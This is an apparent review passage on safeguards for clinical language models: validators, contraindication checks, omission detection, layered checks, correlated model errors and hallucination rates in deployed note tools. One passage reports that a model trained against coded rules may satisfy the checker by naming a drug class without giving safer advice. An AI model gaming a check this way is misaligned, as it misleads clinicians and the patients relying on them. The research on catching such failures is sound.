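The CareGuardAI paper's own example shows that checking an answer can remove useful information. A woman six months pregnant asks whether she can take aspirin. The unguarded model tells her to consult her provider, adds that doctors sometimes recommend a low dose for women at risk of preeclampsia (dangerously high blood pressure in pregnancy), and warns against regular or high doses. The paper treats this answer as prescribing and rates its clinical risk at 4. CareGuardAI's answer refers her to her obstetrician or midwife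 but leaves out the reason for a low dose and the warning about high ones.

### Tracing every number to its source

A validator can check one aspect of free prose exactly, namely whether its numbers appear in the input. Boulanger (2026), in *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support*, uses this check in a bedside system for cardiac intensive care. The system estimates every five minutes how likely a patient is to deteriorate. When the risk crosses a threshold, Claude writes a three-sentence alert, and the software handles it as follows:

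1. It extracts every number in the alert.
2. It looks for each one among the values in the prompt, allowing for rounding and for percentages.
3. It divides the number of matches by the number of values in the alert.
4. If the result is below 0.90, it discards the alert and inserts the risk score and its two main drivers into a fixed template.

A short alert with three numbers is rejected if one of them can't be traced, because two matches out of three give a score of 0.67. An alert with ten numbers could contain one invented value and still pass with a score of exactly 0.90. A hospital that wants to exclude invented doses would have to require a score of 1.00.

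A second check rejects alerts that don't have exactly three sentences or that mention the patient's demographics. Boulanger ran both checks on 180 alerts written from the records of past patients. They rejected seven, all wrongly. Four alerts contained the phrase "white blood cell count", and the software took "white" for a reference to race. The other three mentioned the next 12 hours, the period that the risk score covers, but 12 was missing from the list of permitted values. Boulanger has corrected both faults but reports no detection rate because the checks have not yet caught a real error.

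Even if it worked perfectly, this check would catch only invented numbers, because it ignores the words around them. An alert whose values are all correct can still contain a dangerous conclusion. The check also passes an unsuitable drug if the alert gives no dose.

The evaluated system showed this weakness. Its software described every change in a laboratory value as "rising", even when the value was falling. Claude could therefore be told that a falling troponin was rising, and report worsening heart damage in a patient who was improving. The alert would still pass the check.

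The fixed template had a similar fault. In a constructed example, it listed the blood pressure trend as a main reason for a high risk score, although that trend had lowered the score. The template selected the factors with the largest effect, regardless of direction. Fixed text needs testing with real values in its slots, especially because it appears when something else has already failed.

### Coded contraindication checks

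A validator needs medical rules as well as a list of numbers to catch a dangerous recommendation. Abdullah, Cambria and Živković (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Alignment for Physiologically-Safe Clinical Language Models*, compared such a check with their own method. Software checked each answer against contraindications from the drug database DrugBank and limits for values such as potassium. If the answer broke a rule, the model tried again, up to three times.

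Their own method uses medical knowledge only during training. It scores candidate answers against a large graph of drugs, diseases and their relations, then trains the model to prefer the safer ones. All three systems below start from the same model, Mistral-7B. The physicians counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a physiologically impossible statement.

| System | Answers that pass the coded rules | Hallucination, judged by physicians |
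|---|---|---|
| Ordinary medical fine-tuning | 54.6% | 23.7% |
| The same, with the coded check | 82.4% | 9.8% |
| Trained on the graph, no check at release | 86.4% | 5.1% |

In tests that used only invented cases, the coded check removed more than half of the hallucinations without retraining. The further gain from the graph is less certain, because physicians rated only 100 answers per system and the 95 percent interval around 5.1 runs from 2.2 to 11.3.

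Of the answers, 17.6 percent still broke the rules that the software had just applied. The system evidently kept its last attempt even when it failed. A hospital can prevent this by substituting fixed text or calling a pharmacist after the final failure. A version that told the model which rule it had broken passed only 83.7 percent of the time, so more detailed feedback would not have been enough.

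Abdullah and colleagues warn that a model trained against coded rules may learn to name a class of drugs instead of a specific one, which satisfies the software without making the advice safer. Revising an answer repeatedly could have the same effect, because the process keeps the first draft in which the software detects no problem.

The software can also make errors when it identifies drugs and conditions in prose. If it overlooks "denies" in "the patient denies use of metformin", it checks the rules for a drug the patient doesn't take. "ASA" can mean aspirin or a classification of fitness for surgery. The check will also pass a new drug combination that is missing from the database, and advice that is dangerous only because of a kidney problem nobody mentioned. Abdullah and colleagues recommend combining training with a check at release, because the check has these gaps and their trained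 model still broke a coded rule in 13.6 percent of answers.

### Why checking models miss omissions

All of these checks examine what the draft contains. Fox and colleagues tested whether a checking model can detect omissions. They built pairs of clinical notes that differed by a single error, and each pair came with the transcript of the consultation. In 293 pairs the faulty note lacked a fact from the transcript, such as an allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin, and in 202 pairs it contained an added or altered statement.

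One study tested eight versions of a checking model from the GPT family. The versions differed in whether the prompt asked about missing information, whether the model answered yes or no or gave a score, and whether it judged each note once or eight times. The main measure was how often the model rated a faulty note below the correct version of the same note, with ties counting half, so guessing would score 0.50. Scores ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered statements and from 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions.

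In practice the model has only one note to check, which is harder. When told to look for omissions and answer yes or no, it flagged 40 to 42 percent of the notes with an omission but also 32 percent of the complete notes. Better wording, repeated votes and automatic prompt optimisation didn't produce a usable detector. A Gemini model did better with one of the plain prompts, catching about 20 percent of omissions with a false alarm rate of at most 3.6 percent, though it was allowed more reasoning.

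Fox and colleagues attribute the difference to what the model has to look for. It can compare an invented statement with the transcript, but when asked whether anything is missing, it has no specific statement to compare.

Omissions from a note are easier to catch when a model checks for one fact at a time. One model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note. A second removes doubtful entries and grades the rest by severity. A third checks whether each remaining fact is in the note, and the software flags the note if a critical fact is missing. A cheaper version does all of this in a single prompt and lets the model reason at length.

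| | Separate steps | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission that it flags | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Notes with a critical omission that it flags | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Complete notes that it flags | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What the reviewer receives | The missing fact and its severity | A score |

(The rates for the single prompt come from the majority of three runs.)

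The software has to act on individual facts instead of an average over all of them. A note contains about 38 facts, so one missing allergy barely changes the share present. That share averaged 95.3 percent in complete notes and 92.9 percent in notes with an omission. In a smaller test where both methods raised equally many false alarms, the rule about critical facts caught 20.6 percent of omissions, compared with 7.6 percent for a threshold on the average.

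These rates are an improvement, but most omissions still go undetected. If 100 of 1,000 notes had an omission, the separate steps would flag about 25 of them, along with 24 complete notes. The single prompt would flag 37 of the notes with omissions, along with 56 complete notes. A false alarm that names the supposedly missing allergy is easier to deal with than one that gives only a score.

Real notes were harder to check. In a set of 261 notes from commercial products, the separate steps flagged 22.4 percent of the notes that an earlier review had found free of errors, and the single prompt flagged 44.2 percent. Some of those flags may have been correct, because the earlier review could have missed omissions. With a new threshold, the single prompt caught 32.2 percent of omissions with 5.2 percent false alarms, so a hospital has to set the threshold using its own notes.

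Both methods almost always missed an omission when the fact appeared elsewhere in the note, such as an allergy left out of the allergy section but mentioned in the treatment plan. The separate steps flagged none of 57 such notes and the single prompt flagged four. A pharmacist who looks only at the allergy section will miss the allergy, though someone who reads the whole note can still find it.

A list of facts also doesn't replace the ordinary check for invented statements. The separate steps, scored by the share of facts present, reached only 0.66 on added or altered statements, because an invented statement doesn't remove any facts from the list. A hospital also can't rely on physicians to catch omissions, since those in the experiment by Biro and colleagues missed them about as often as other errors.

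### Metformin: four drafts and three checks

Each check would catch different mistakes for the patient whose eGFR was 48 last year and 27 yesterday. The table is based on the assumptions that the coded check reads the latest eGFR directly from the laboratory system and that the list of facts contains both values. The outcomes are inferred from how the checks work, and nobody has tested the checks on this case.

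| Draft | Number tracing | Coded contraindication check | List of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| "eGFR 48, stable. Continue metformin." | Passes | Stops it | Flags the missing 27 |
| "eGFR 38. Continue metformin." | Stops it | Stops it | Flags both missing values |
| "eGFR fell from 48 to 27. Continue metformin." | Passes | Stops it | Passes |
| "eGFR 27. Stop metformin." | Passes | Passes | Flags the missing 48 |

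The coded check stops every draft that would keep the patient on metformin, but only because it uses the eGFR from the laboratory. If it used the value in the draft, it would accept the first draft. The last draft gives the right advice about metformin but omits the fall in eGFR from 48, and only the list of facts reveals the omission.

A model that checks whether the record supports a draft would probably reject the draft with the invented 38. It could easily accept the first draft, because last year's note contains both the 48 and the advice to continue.

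If the patient were asking instead of the physician, a screening model like g-AMIE's should block all four drafts, since "continue" and "stop" are both individual advice. This would withhold the correct answer along with the dangerous one, so the replacement text has to tell the patient to contact the prescriber promptly, and the software should alert the clinic in case the patient doesn't.

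## How the methods compare and combine

Most evidence so far comes from comparing a model that uses one method with the same model without it. A hospital choosing between methods needs results for several of them on the same task. The studies that provide such results mostly concern data extraction, which is easy to test because ordinary software can compare the extracted fields with a reference answer.

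### Training, schemas and prompts on the same task

The usual score is F1, calculated from precision (P, the share of extracted items that are right) and recall (R, the share of true items found):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If a letter names ten drugs and the model lists eight, six of them correctly, its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.60 and its F1 is 0.67. A model that lists only one drug, correctly, has perfect precision but an F1 of 0.18, so a model can't get a high F1 by listing only the few drugs it is most sure of.

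*Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* tested nine open models on 433 sentences from published case reports. The models had to find every relevant expression, about 30 per sentence, and sort them into more than 100 categories. Without fine-tuning, the best model had an F1 score of 0.337. Forcing the output into a JSON schema changed F1 by between −0.014 and +0.008 in seven of the models. The other two reason before they answer, and one of them fell from 0.150 to 0.000 when the schema also covered its reasoning. After fine-tuning on 1,672 sentences, the eight models with at least 13 billion weights scored 0.882 to 0.914. Two BERT models, an older and much smaller type that labels the words in a text instead of writing an answer, scored 0.836 and 0.841 after training on the same sentences.

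The gap between prompting and training is so wide partly because the prompt listed labels such as "judge-None-others" without the definitions or examples an untrained model would need to apply them as the annotators did. A hospital that wants only drug names and doses would probably gain less from training.

The limit on answer length mattered more than the schema. When the software cut answers off at 900 tokens, the same eight fine-tuned models scored 0.817 to 0.830, below BERT. Answers for about a fifth of the sentences reached the limit, but those sentences contained about half of the items to be found.

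In *STAGE*, Ahn, Son and Yu (2026) compared two methods, training and a grammar, on 851 artificial reports built from spreadsheets. They used Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and about 18,500 training examples of the same kind.

| Qwen3-4B | Output fits the schema | Values correct | Whole output correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 92.1% | 69.1% | 38.4% |
| Prompt and grammar | 95.2% | 66.9% | 34.3% |
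| Fine-tuned | 98.2% | 90.7% | 74.3% |
| Fine-tuned, with grammar | 94.1% | 88.5% | 74.5% |

(The first two rows cover the 798 reports whose schemas the grammar software could process, and the last two cover all 851.)

The grammar raised schema validity by three points and lowered value accuracy by two. In theory, masking can lower accuracy this way when the grammar blocks a layout that the scoring would accept. Training raised value accuracy by 22 points. Adding the grammar to the trained model seems to have made it worse, but that result includes 53 schemas that the grammar software couldn't process, and Ahn and colleagues don't explain how they handled them.

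Training helped only when the examples were suitable. When Ahn and colleagues trained the same model on three other datasets, value accuracy fell by 9 to 35 points. The gain also did not carry over to 194 real documents, such as tax forms and vehicle valuations. On these, the trained model's output fitted the schema more often than the untrained model's (84.9 versus 78.0 percent), but a smaller share of its values were correct (34.5 versus 39.1 percent).

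*Understanding Tradeoffs in Clinical Text Extraction* (2026) compares prompting, fine-tuning and retrieval for listing the diagnoses, procedures and medications in 89 discharge summaries from a US hospital. GPT-4o-mini with a plain prompt had an F1 of 0.125 when only identical wording counted and 0.236 when similar spelling was enough. BioClinicalBERT, a small model fine-tuned on 276 summaries, scored 0.201 and 0.608. The retrieval step only replaced GPT-4o-mini's terms with the closest standard ones. It raised the similar-spelling score for diagnoses from 0.123 to 0.162 but otherwise changed little, since it couldn't add anything the model had missed.

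The 0.608 is less impressive than it looks because the scoring accepted any two terms that were at least 60 percent alike. By that measure, "hypotension" matches "hypertension" (83 percent). BioClinicalBERT picks its answers from a fixed list of labels, apparently the same labels as in the reference answers, so a correct choice should match exactly. Most of the rise from 0.201 to 0.608 therefore probably comes from labels that only resemble the right one. A separate problem lowers every method's score. The reference answers came from billing codes and prescriptions instead of the summaries, so a drug that the summary never mentions counts as an omission.

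All three studies favour training when the output has a fixed form and there are plenty of matching examples. The two that tested a schema found that it did little to improve the content. The size of training's advantage on a hospital's own records remains uncertain.

### Why advice is different

In extraction, the answer is in the text and there is usually only one, whereas advice may depend on a fact that nobody recorded, and several answers may be acceptable. The right advice also changes when guidelines change, while the drugs listed in a 2015 discharge summary stay the same. Fine-tuning can also erode a model's safety training, which matters more when a patient asks the model for a dose than when the model fills in a form.

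Whether training or retrieval works better depends on the questions. *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) reports that medical fine-tuning significantly improved a model with 4 billion weights on US licensing exam questions, but giving it textbook passages did not. By contrast, Vollmer and colleagues found that their models were judged to hallucinate much less when given the guideline. Exam questions draw on broader knowledge than a few retrieved passages usually supply.

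A more informative answer can also break a scope rule. In *When Retrieval Helps* (2026), adding retrieved passages to every mental-health question made a fine-tuned model's answers more specific, but more of them were flagged for giving medical advice, and their overall quality fell. Retrieving passages only for selected questions improved overall quality, and the number of flagged answers stayed at zero. An F1 score for extraction would not detect this kind of problem.

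### The methods side by side

Nobody has compared all the methods on one clinical task, so the accuracy column in this table is a rough judgement from separate studies.

| Method | What it guarantees | Cost of a rule change | Effect on accuracy | Typical failure | Who can operate it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Nothing | New examples, retraining, full retest | Large gain on a fixed task, possible loss elsewhere | Old rule returns in unusual cases | Machine-learning team with access to the weights |
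| System prompt | Nothing | Edit a sentence and retest | Moderate gain, varies by model | Model ignores the rule, especially in long chats | Clinician or pharmacist, with someone to run tests |
| Retrieval | Nothing about the answer | Replace a document | Large gain on guideline questions, small on diagnosis | Search misses the passage or finds an old one | IT staff and a guideline editor |
| Constrained decoding | Valid format, if the answer is complete | Edit the schema and retest | Little change in content, occasionally a large loss | Valid but wrong output | Developer, if the vendor allows it |
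| Approved or quoted text | Exact wording | Edit the text | Depends on the selection | Genuine text for the wrong question | Clinicians write, a developer connects |
| Coded calculator | Same result for the same inputs | Edit and test the code | High if the inputs are right | Wrong or outdated input | Developer and pharmacist |
| Validator | Blocks whatever it recognises, if nothing bypasses it | Edit and test a rule | Removes only errors it can recognise | False alarms, or errors that fit the rules | Developer and pharmacist |
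| Checking model | Nothing | Edit its prompt and retest | Modest gain | Missed omissions, needless blocks | Developer, with clinicians to label test cases |

The disadvantage of fine-tuning grows over time because newer general models overtake the fine-tuned one. *Training-Free Adaptation of New-Generation LLMs using Legacy Clinical Models* (Ronaghi, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell if a statement follows from a clinical note. An older model with extensive clinical training scored 0.539, and a newer general model without it scored 0.858.

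They also found a way to reuse the old training. Their software takes the new model's 20 most likely next tokens and ranks them by

log p_new + log p_clinical − log p_base

where p_clinical and p_base are the token's probabilities under the old model with and without clinical training. The last two terms add only what the clinical training changed. The combination did better than the new model alone on 8 of 12 measures. However, the share of radiology summaries judged free of risk fell from 65.0 to 56.7 percent, and the software has to run three models at once. Ronaghi and colleagues did not test whether the method can carry over a specific rule such as a dose limit.

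### The arithmetic of layers

Since every method has gaps, hospitals combine them. How much a second check adds depends on whether it catches what the first one missed.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 drafts break a rule and each of two checks misses 20 percent of violations. The first check lets 20 faulty drafts through. If the second check's misses are independent of the first's, it misses 20 percent of those 20, and 4 drafts reach the user, or 0.4 percent of the total. If both checks miss the same drafts, the second catches nothing new and 20 get through, or 2 percent. In general, the share of drafts released with a violation is

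v × m₁ × m₂|₁

where v is the share that break a rule, m₁ is the first check's miss rate, and m₂|₁ is the share of the first check's misses that the second check also misses. A test of the second check by itself doesn't reveal m₂|₁. If it is 60 percent instead of 20, 1.2 percent of drafts slip through, three times as many as the independent calculation predicts. To measure it, a hospital has to run both checks on the same faulty drafts.

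False alarms also add up. If each check wrongly stops 5 percent of the 900 correct drafts, one check stops 45 and two independent checks stop about 88.

In *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) used a simulation to measure the effect of layers. Six models completed 91 versions of radiology paperwork tasks, such as recording whether anyone had reported an urgent finding to the treating team. In 43 versions, one document contained a plausible but misleading statement. For example, a transfer letter put a collapsed lung on the wrong side.

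With only basic system checks such as access permissions, 19.4 percent of runs contained a high-severity error, meaning one that could immediately affect care. The figure was 16.7 percent with 11 coded rules and 13.2 percent with the rules plus a checking model. About two thirds of the errors therefore remained with both layers in place, and the improvement from the rules alone could be due to chance. Of the 595 actions the layers blocked, 68 percent would have been correct. These blocks didn't measurably reduce the number of tasks completed correctly, because the models could revise and resubmit, but in a hospital each needless block wastes time.

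Both layers had trouble with the misleading documents. The rules could confirm that a cited letter existed and belonged to the right patient, but not which lung had collapsed. The checking model read the same misleading letter as the model it was checking. When Eminovic and colleagues replaced the checking model with the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 for two of the six models, errors did not fall further.

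### Why checks share blind spots

When the same model drafts and checks an answer, both steps use the same weights, so if last year's note led it to renew metformin in the draft, that note will probably lead it to approve the renewal on review. Starting the review in a new conversation removes the draft's reasoning from the prompt but doesn't remove this tendency.

Using a different model helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent for random guessing. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even across companies. Shared errors can also make a majority vote wrong. In *Do Large Language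 Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 98.4 percent of the legal questions were answered correctly by at least one of 15 models, but a majority vote got only 84.3 percent right, less than the best single model (90.5 percent).

Multiple-choice questions probably exaggerate the problem, because they offer few ways to be wrong and one wrong option is often tempting. Song (2026) ran a test closer to checking a draft in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, with 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code and technical writing. Two separate reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7 percent of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7 percent. But this was not significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest of the other models, found, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than from combining two different models.

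A check is more likely to be independent if it uses different information, as when a coded rule reads the eGFR directly from the laboratory system. *Deterministic Integrity Gates for LLM-Assisted Clinical Manuscript Preparation* (2026) recommends using fixed checks wherever they are sufficient and a language model only for what requires interpretation. A coded rule and a model can still both fail if the new result never reached the laboratory system.

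### Matching methods to tasks

Nobody has tested the following combinations as a whole. They are based on how the individual methods performed.

For visit notes, the hospital can use a prompt with the "not mentioned" rule and a small schema for each section. The schema allows empty fields and includes a field for a supporting line from the transcript. A checking model should then look for missing facts one at a time. The physician who signs the note can start with the facts the checks flagged. Fine-tuning is worth considering only if the hospital has thousands of carefully corrected notes and a format that rarely changes.

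Answers to guideline questions depend most on the document collection, so someone has to keep it current. Retrieval finds the relevant sections, and the model returns line numbers from them, as in Ive and colleagues' system, or nothing when no guideline applies.

In dose checks, the language model should do as little as possible. Software reads the eGFR and weight from the record, a coded rule applies the dose limits, and the prescription is held if a value is missing. If a value exists only in free text, the model enters it into a form along with its date and source line, and a pharmacist confirms the entry if the value would change the dose.

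Patient messages need checks both before and after the model writes a reply. The first filter should be set to allow more false alarms so that it misses fewer emergencies. It sends possible emergencies to a nurse and immediately sends the patient a fixed message. For all other messages, the software repeats the rules to the model at each turn, and a screening model, preferably from a different developer, checks the draft for individual medical advice. If a draft fails, an approved message replaces it and a member of staff takes over. Much of this depends on models judging free text correctly, so the hospital should plan for more human backup here than for dose checks.

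### One hospital's combination

Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels, uses several of these methods every day. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025, PLOS Digital Health) describes an assistant that staff open inside the hospital's record system. It uses the open model Qwen3-235B on the hospital's own server. After a one-month trial with 28 physicians, the hospital offered it to all physicians, nurses and students. Between May and October 2025, 1,028 people used it for 14,910 conversations. They mostly looked up specific information (36.8 percent), asked for summaries (26.5 percent) or drafted notes (20.7 percent). Clinical decision support accounted for 11.0 percent.

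The hospital constrains the assistant mainly through retrieval. The software gives the model the patient's allergies, chronic conditions, medications and immunisations, with the date of each entry, and up to 20 of the hospital's own documents. It can add the ten most recent documents from other providers, and the model can search a selection of medical literature. Constrained decoding keeps outputs in the format that other software requires. Each answer lists the sources consulted, and version records identify the build of the model that produced it. Selected physicians try updates in their own work before everyone receives them.

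Griot and colleagues describe neither a dose validator nor a model that checks answers before release, though they suggest adding automated detection of unsafe answers later. The dated entries they list don't include laboratory results, so the assistant would probably have to find the metformin patient's eGFR in a note or letter.

In this study, Griot and colleagues measured use but not safety. They deliberately left out clinical outcomes and time saved, and did not check a sample of answers for errors. The only evidence of answer quality from the hospital-wide period is 190 voluntary ratings (90 positive and 100 negative), which cover less than 1 percent of the answers.

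Such ratings are a poor guide to accuracy. During the trial, one physician rated an answer positively while commenting that it had attributed surgery on two eye muscles to only one. Omission was the most common reason given for a negative rating. At least one omission occurred because the software had not indexed the pathology results correctly, which no instruction or schema could have fixed. Griot and colleagues didn't compare the assistant with and without any of its constraints, so it is unknown how many errors the source lists, the dated entries or the schema prevented.

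## Errors that remain after the constraints

Griot and colleagues did not count the mistakes that their hospital's assistant still makes. The most detailed count for note drafting comes from Asgari and colleagues, whose doctors compared notes with consultation transcripts sentence by sentence. They ran 18 experiments with different prompts and workflows, each on 25 consultations, which produced 450 notes. A 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote nearly all of them, and clinicians wrote one set for comparison. Everyone on Asgari's team worked for Tortus AI, which has its own note-drafting product.

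### What a rate of 1.47 percent means

The doctors found 191 hallucinated sentences. Of these, 82 were fabrications with no basis in the transcript, 56 contradicted a clinically relevant fact, 33 mixed up unrelated topics, and 20 gave a cause that nobody had stated. Major hallucinations were most common in the treatment plan, the section with instructions for colleagues and patients.

| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
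|---|---|---|
| Unit | Sentences in the note | Sentences in the transcript |
| Sentences checked | 12,999 | 49,590 |
| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of hallucinations) | 286 (16.7% of omissions) |
| Errors per note | 0.42 | 3.8 |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

The two percentages have different denominators, so comparing them directly is misleading. The average note had nine times as many omissions as hallucinations, although the omission percentage is only about twice as high. Transcripts also contain greetings and small talk that belong in no note, which makes the omission rate look lower.

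The notes had more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations. Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely than omissions to affect care, which is true of a single error, since 44 percent of hallucinations were major, compared with a smaller share of omissions.

A rate per sentence also sounds smaller than the same rate per note. If each sentence has a 1.47 percent chance of being a hallucination, independently of the others, the chance that a 30-sentence note contains at least one is

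1 − (1 − 0.0147)^30 ≈ 0.36

or 36 percent. For major hallucinations alone, it is about 18 percent.

In practice, errors cluster. One experiment produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations, and treating it separately from the other 17 experiments lowers the expected share of affected notes to about 31 percent. Clustering within notes would lower it further. For example, if affected notes had two hallucinations each on average, the overall average of 0.42 hallucinations per note would mean that 21 percent of notes were affected.

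### How prompts and workflow changed the rates

The 1.47 percent is an average over good and bad setups, and the differences between them were large. Each row below covers 25 notes.

| Experiment | Hallucinations | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3: structured prompt | 4 major, 5 minor | 24 | 114 |
| 8: structured prompt with more detailed rules | 1 major, plus minor ones | 10 | 74 |
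| 5: list the facts first, then write the note | 25 major, 29 minor | 47 | 188 |
| 6: JSON output | 4 in total | 61 | 130 |
| 11: JSON output with a revised prompt | 2 major, 1 minor | 0 | 54 |

The rules added for Experiment 8 included recording important negative findings and marking missing information as unknown. Between Experiments 6 and 11, the researchers added similar style rules and fixed the headings. Both comparisons involve several changes at once, so they don't show which rule helped.

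Experiment 5 had the worst results, although its method resembles the fact-by-fact checking that helped models find omissions in finished notes. The difference is probably that the writer depends on the list, so an allergy the model leaves off the list can't reach the note. If a checker misses an allergy that is already in the note, the allergy stays there.

The best results are less certain than they look. Asgari and colleagues revised their prompts on the same consultations they used for testing, which favours the later versions. The sample was also small, and finding no major omissions in 25 notes is compatible with a true rate as high as about one affected note in nine. They rate risks by combining the likelihood of an error with the harm it could do, as makers of medical devices do. Their lowest likelihood category is below 1 percent, which 25 notes are too few to measure because a single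 affected note is already 4 percent.

The clinicians' own notes had slightly more hallucinations than the model's but fewer omissions, so replacing them with the model's drafts may slightly reduce hallucinations but increase omissions.

### Counting errors in deployed products

*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial products on the same 142 consultations. One AI model proposed thousands of possible errors in the 565 notes, and a panel of models then tried to refute the more important ones. At least one error survived in 31.3 percent of notes. The products had no access to patient records, which could have supplied the patient identities and dates that they invented. Excluding those errors lowers the figure to 24.8 percent.

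Many of the errors concerned allergies and medicines. Two of the products also added physical examinations to notes on telephone consultations. In one call the clinician said that an examination was impossible, but the note described a rash under "physical examination".

Fox and colleagues then changed only the instruction given to the reviewing model. The model confirmed 9.3 percent of the proposed errors in a sample under a strict instruction and 79.0 percent under a lenient one. Depending on the standard, between 28 and 97 percent of the sampled notes contained an error. A vendor's error rate is therefore hard to interpret without the instructions given to the reviewer.

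The unit of measurement matters just as much for a widely quoted error rate in summaries of hospital records. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes a preprint by Bodanki and colleagues on Epic's IP Insights, a tool built into the record system of a group of seven hospitals. The researchers evaluated 706 summaries from 445 patient encounters, using software that split each summary into small factual statements and checked them for hallucinations. They developed the software on 30 summaries and compared it with physicians' judgements on five more. In the remaining 671, it flagged 11.79 percent of 40,452 statements as hallucinations.

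The 12 percent is a share of statements, not of summaries or patients. The average summary had about 60 statements, and the detector flagged seven of them, so most summaries probably contained at least one flagged statement. The detector disagreed with physicians on about 3 percent of statements in the validation set. If the other summaries followed the same pattern, the true rate would be closer to 9 percent if all the disagreements were false alarms, and nearly 15 percent if they were all misses. Five summaries are also a small basis for trusting a detector, and Yesil Science doesn't report how many of the flagged statements could have affected care.

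The tool used an average of 5.8 percent of the available notes. Hospital records contain many repetitive and outdated notes, so the share of notes left out doesn't measure how much relevant information was lost. Selecting notes is also partly a design choice. An earlier Epic tool, described in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, summarised only certain types of note and could handle 8,192 tokens in total, including its own output. But if the one relevant allergy is recorded only in an unused note, instructing the model to be accurate won't put it in the summary.

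Bodanki and colleagues also compared 385 pairs of original and regenerated summaries, and only 37.9 percent of the pairs had the same meaning. Two physicians who open the same record may therefore read different accounts of it. Of the clinicians, 45.9 percent felt comfortable relying on the output with little verification, which seems high given about seven flagged statements per summary. Yesil Science interprets the same figure as a sign that clinicians are sceptical.

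### Errors of reasoning

Some of these errors would remain even with better sources. In *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025), Kim and colleagues tested 11 models on seven tasks that involved medical reasoning and retrieving biomedical information. Physicians traced 64 to 72 percent of the remaining hallucinations to faulty reasoning about causes or time rather than missing knowledge.

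Asgari and colleagues found that only 20 of 191 hallucinations concerned causes. Much of the difference between this result and that of Kim and colleagues comes from the tasks. A model that drafts a note mostly restates what people said, while many of the questions in Kim's study required reasoning. A hospital should therefore expect more reasoning errors from an assistant that gives advice than from one that writes notes.

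The seven general-purpose models gave hallucination-free responses a median of 76.6 percent of the time, compared with 51.3 percent for the four medical models. The published test statistic implies that the general model did better in 27 of the 28 pairings of a general model with a medical one. But the general models included Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest of 2025, so the comparison mixes the effect of medical training with differences in size and overall ability. The comparison supports choosing a strong general model over a weaker medical one, but it doesn't show that medical training makes a given model hallucinate more.

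Telling a model to reason step by step significantly reduced hallucinations in 86.4 percent of the comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 87.6 to over 97 percent. Retrieval alone is unlikely to do the same for these errors, because a model may have both eGFR values for the metformin patient and still treat the older one as current.

### Ranking by number and by severity

A hospital that compares setups only by their major hallucinations may choose the wrong one. In a study by Asgari and colleagues, experiment 8 had one major hallucination and ten major omissions, while experiment 11 had two major hallucinations and no major omissions. Counting only hallucinations would favor experiment 8, even though it had 11 major errors in total and experiment 11 had 2.

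In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) examined the same problem in orthodontics. They asked five models 100 questions each, 45 of which contained something fictitious, such as a bracket system or treatment protocol. They classed an error as "clinical" if it could change treatment, "operational" if it could waste time or money, and "epistemic" if it only made the answer harder to verify.

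Of the 500 answers, 449 (89.8 percent) contained some hallucination, but only 65 (13.0 percent) contained a clinical one. Most of the other 384 answers with hallucinations had citations that the software could not verify. The share of answers with any hallucination ranged from 73 to 100 percent between models. For clinical errors the range was only 10 to 16 percent, and no two models differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. The models also ranked differently on clinical errors than on hallucinations overall, but each made so few clinical errors that this ranking could easily change in another test.

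Clinical errors also tended to occur on the same questions in all five models. The correlation within questions was 0.83 for clinical errors and 0.07 for hallucinations of any kind, where 1 would mean that the models always succeed or fail together. The scoring partly explains this pattern, because it could record most clinical errors only on questions with an invented element. The pattern is still consistent with the earlier evidence that a second model has many of the same weaknesses as the first.

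Nearly half the questions were traps, so the 13 percent figure is not an estimate of everyday risk. Allaf and Ozcan chose the severity levels after their primary analysis, and their categories don't include omissions. A hospital needs its own severity scale and should agree on it before seeing the results.

### Four causes and what reaches them

To choose a remedy, a hospital needs to know an error's cause as well as its severity. The remaining errors have four main causes.

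A **wrong-source error** is a statement based on an outdated document, another patient's data or nothing in the record. Examples include renewing metformin because of last year's eGFR of 48 and the 82 fabrications that Asgari and colleagues counted.

A model can have the right passage and still misunderstand it. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a test in African primary care, evaluators found hallucinated content in 50 of 1,469 responses (3.4 percent). In 14 of these, the model misidentified a drug or wrongly expanded an abbreviation. In one, it took "FGC" to mean "female genital circumcision" when the clinician had meant "fair general condition".

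In a **wrong inference**, the facts are right but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. The same test included eight misinterpreted measurements. For example, the model flagged an oxygen saturation of 95 percent as abnormal, although the patient was in Nairobi, about 1,800 metres above sea level. A validator with a sea-level threshold would also wrongly flag this reading.

A false reason for a real event is harder for software to detect. An AI summary in *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* stated that a doctor had increased a patient's diabetes medication "due to worsening control". According to the record, the doctor had increased the metformin because the patient tolerated the starting dose, and the repeat blood sugar test had not yet been done. A check that looks up the drug and the dose would find nothing wrong, because the doctor did increase the dose.

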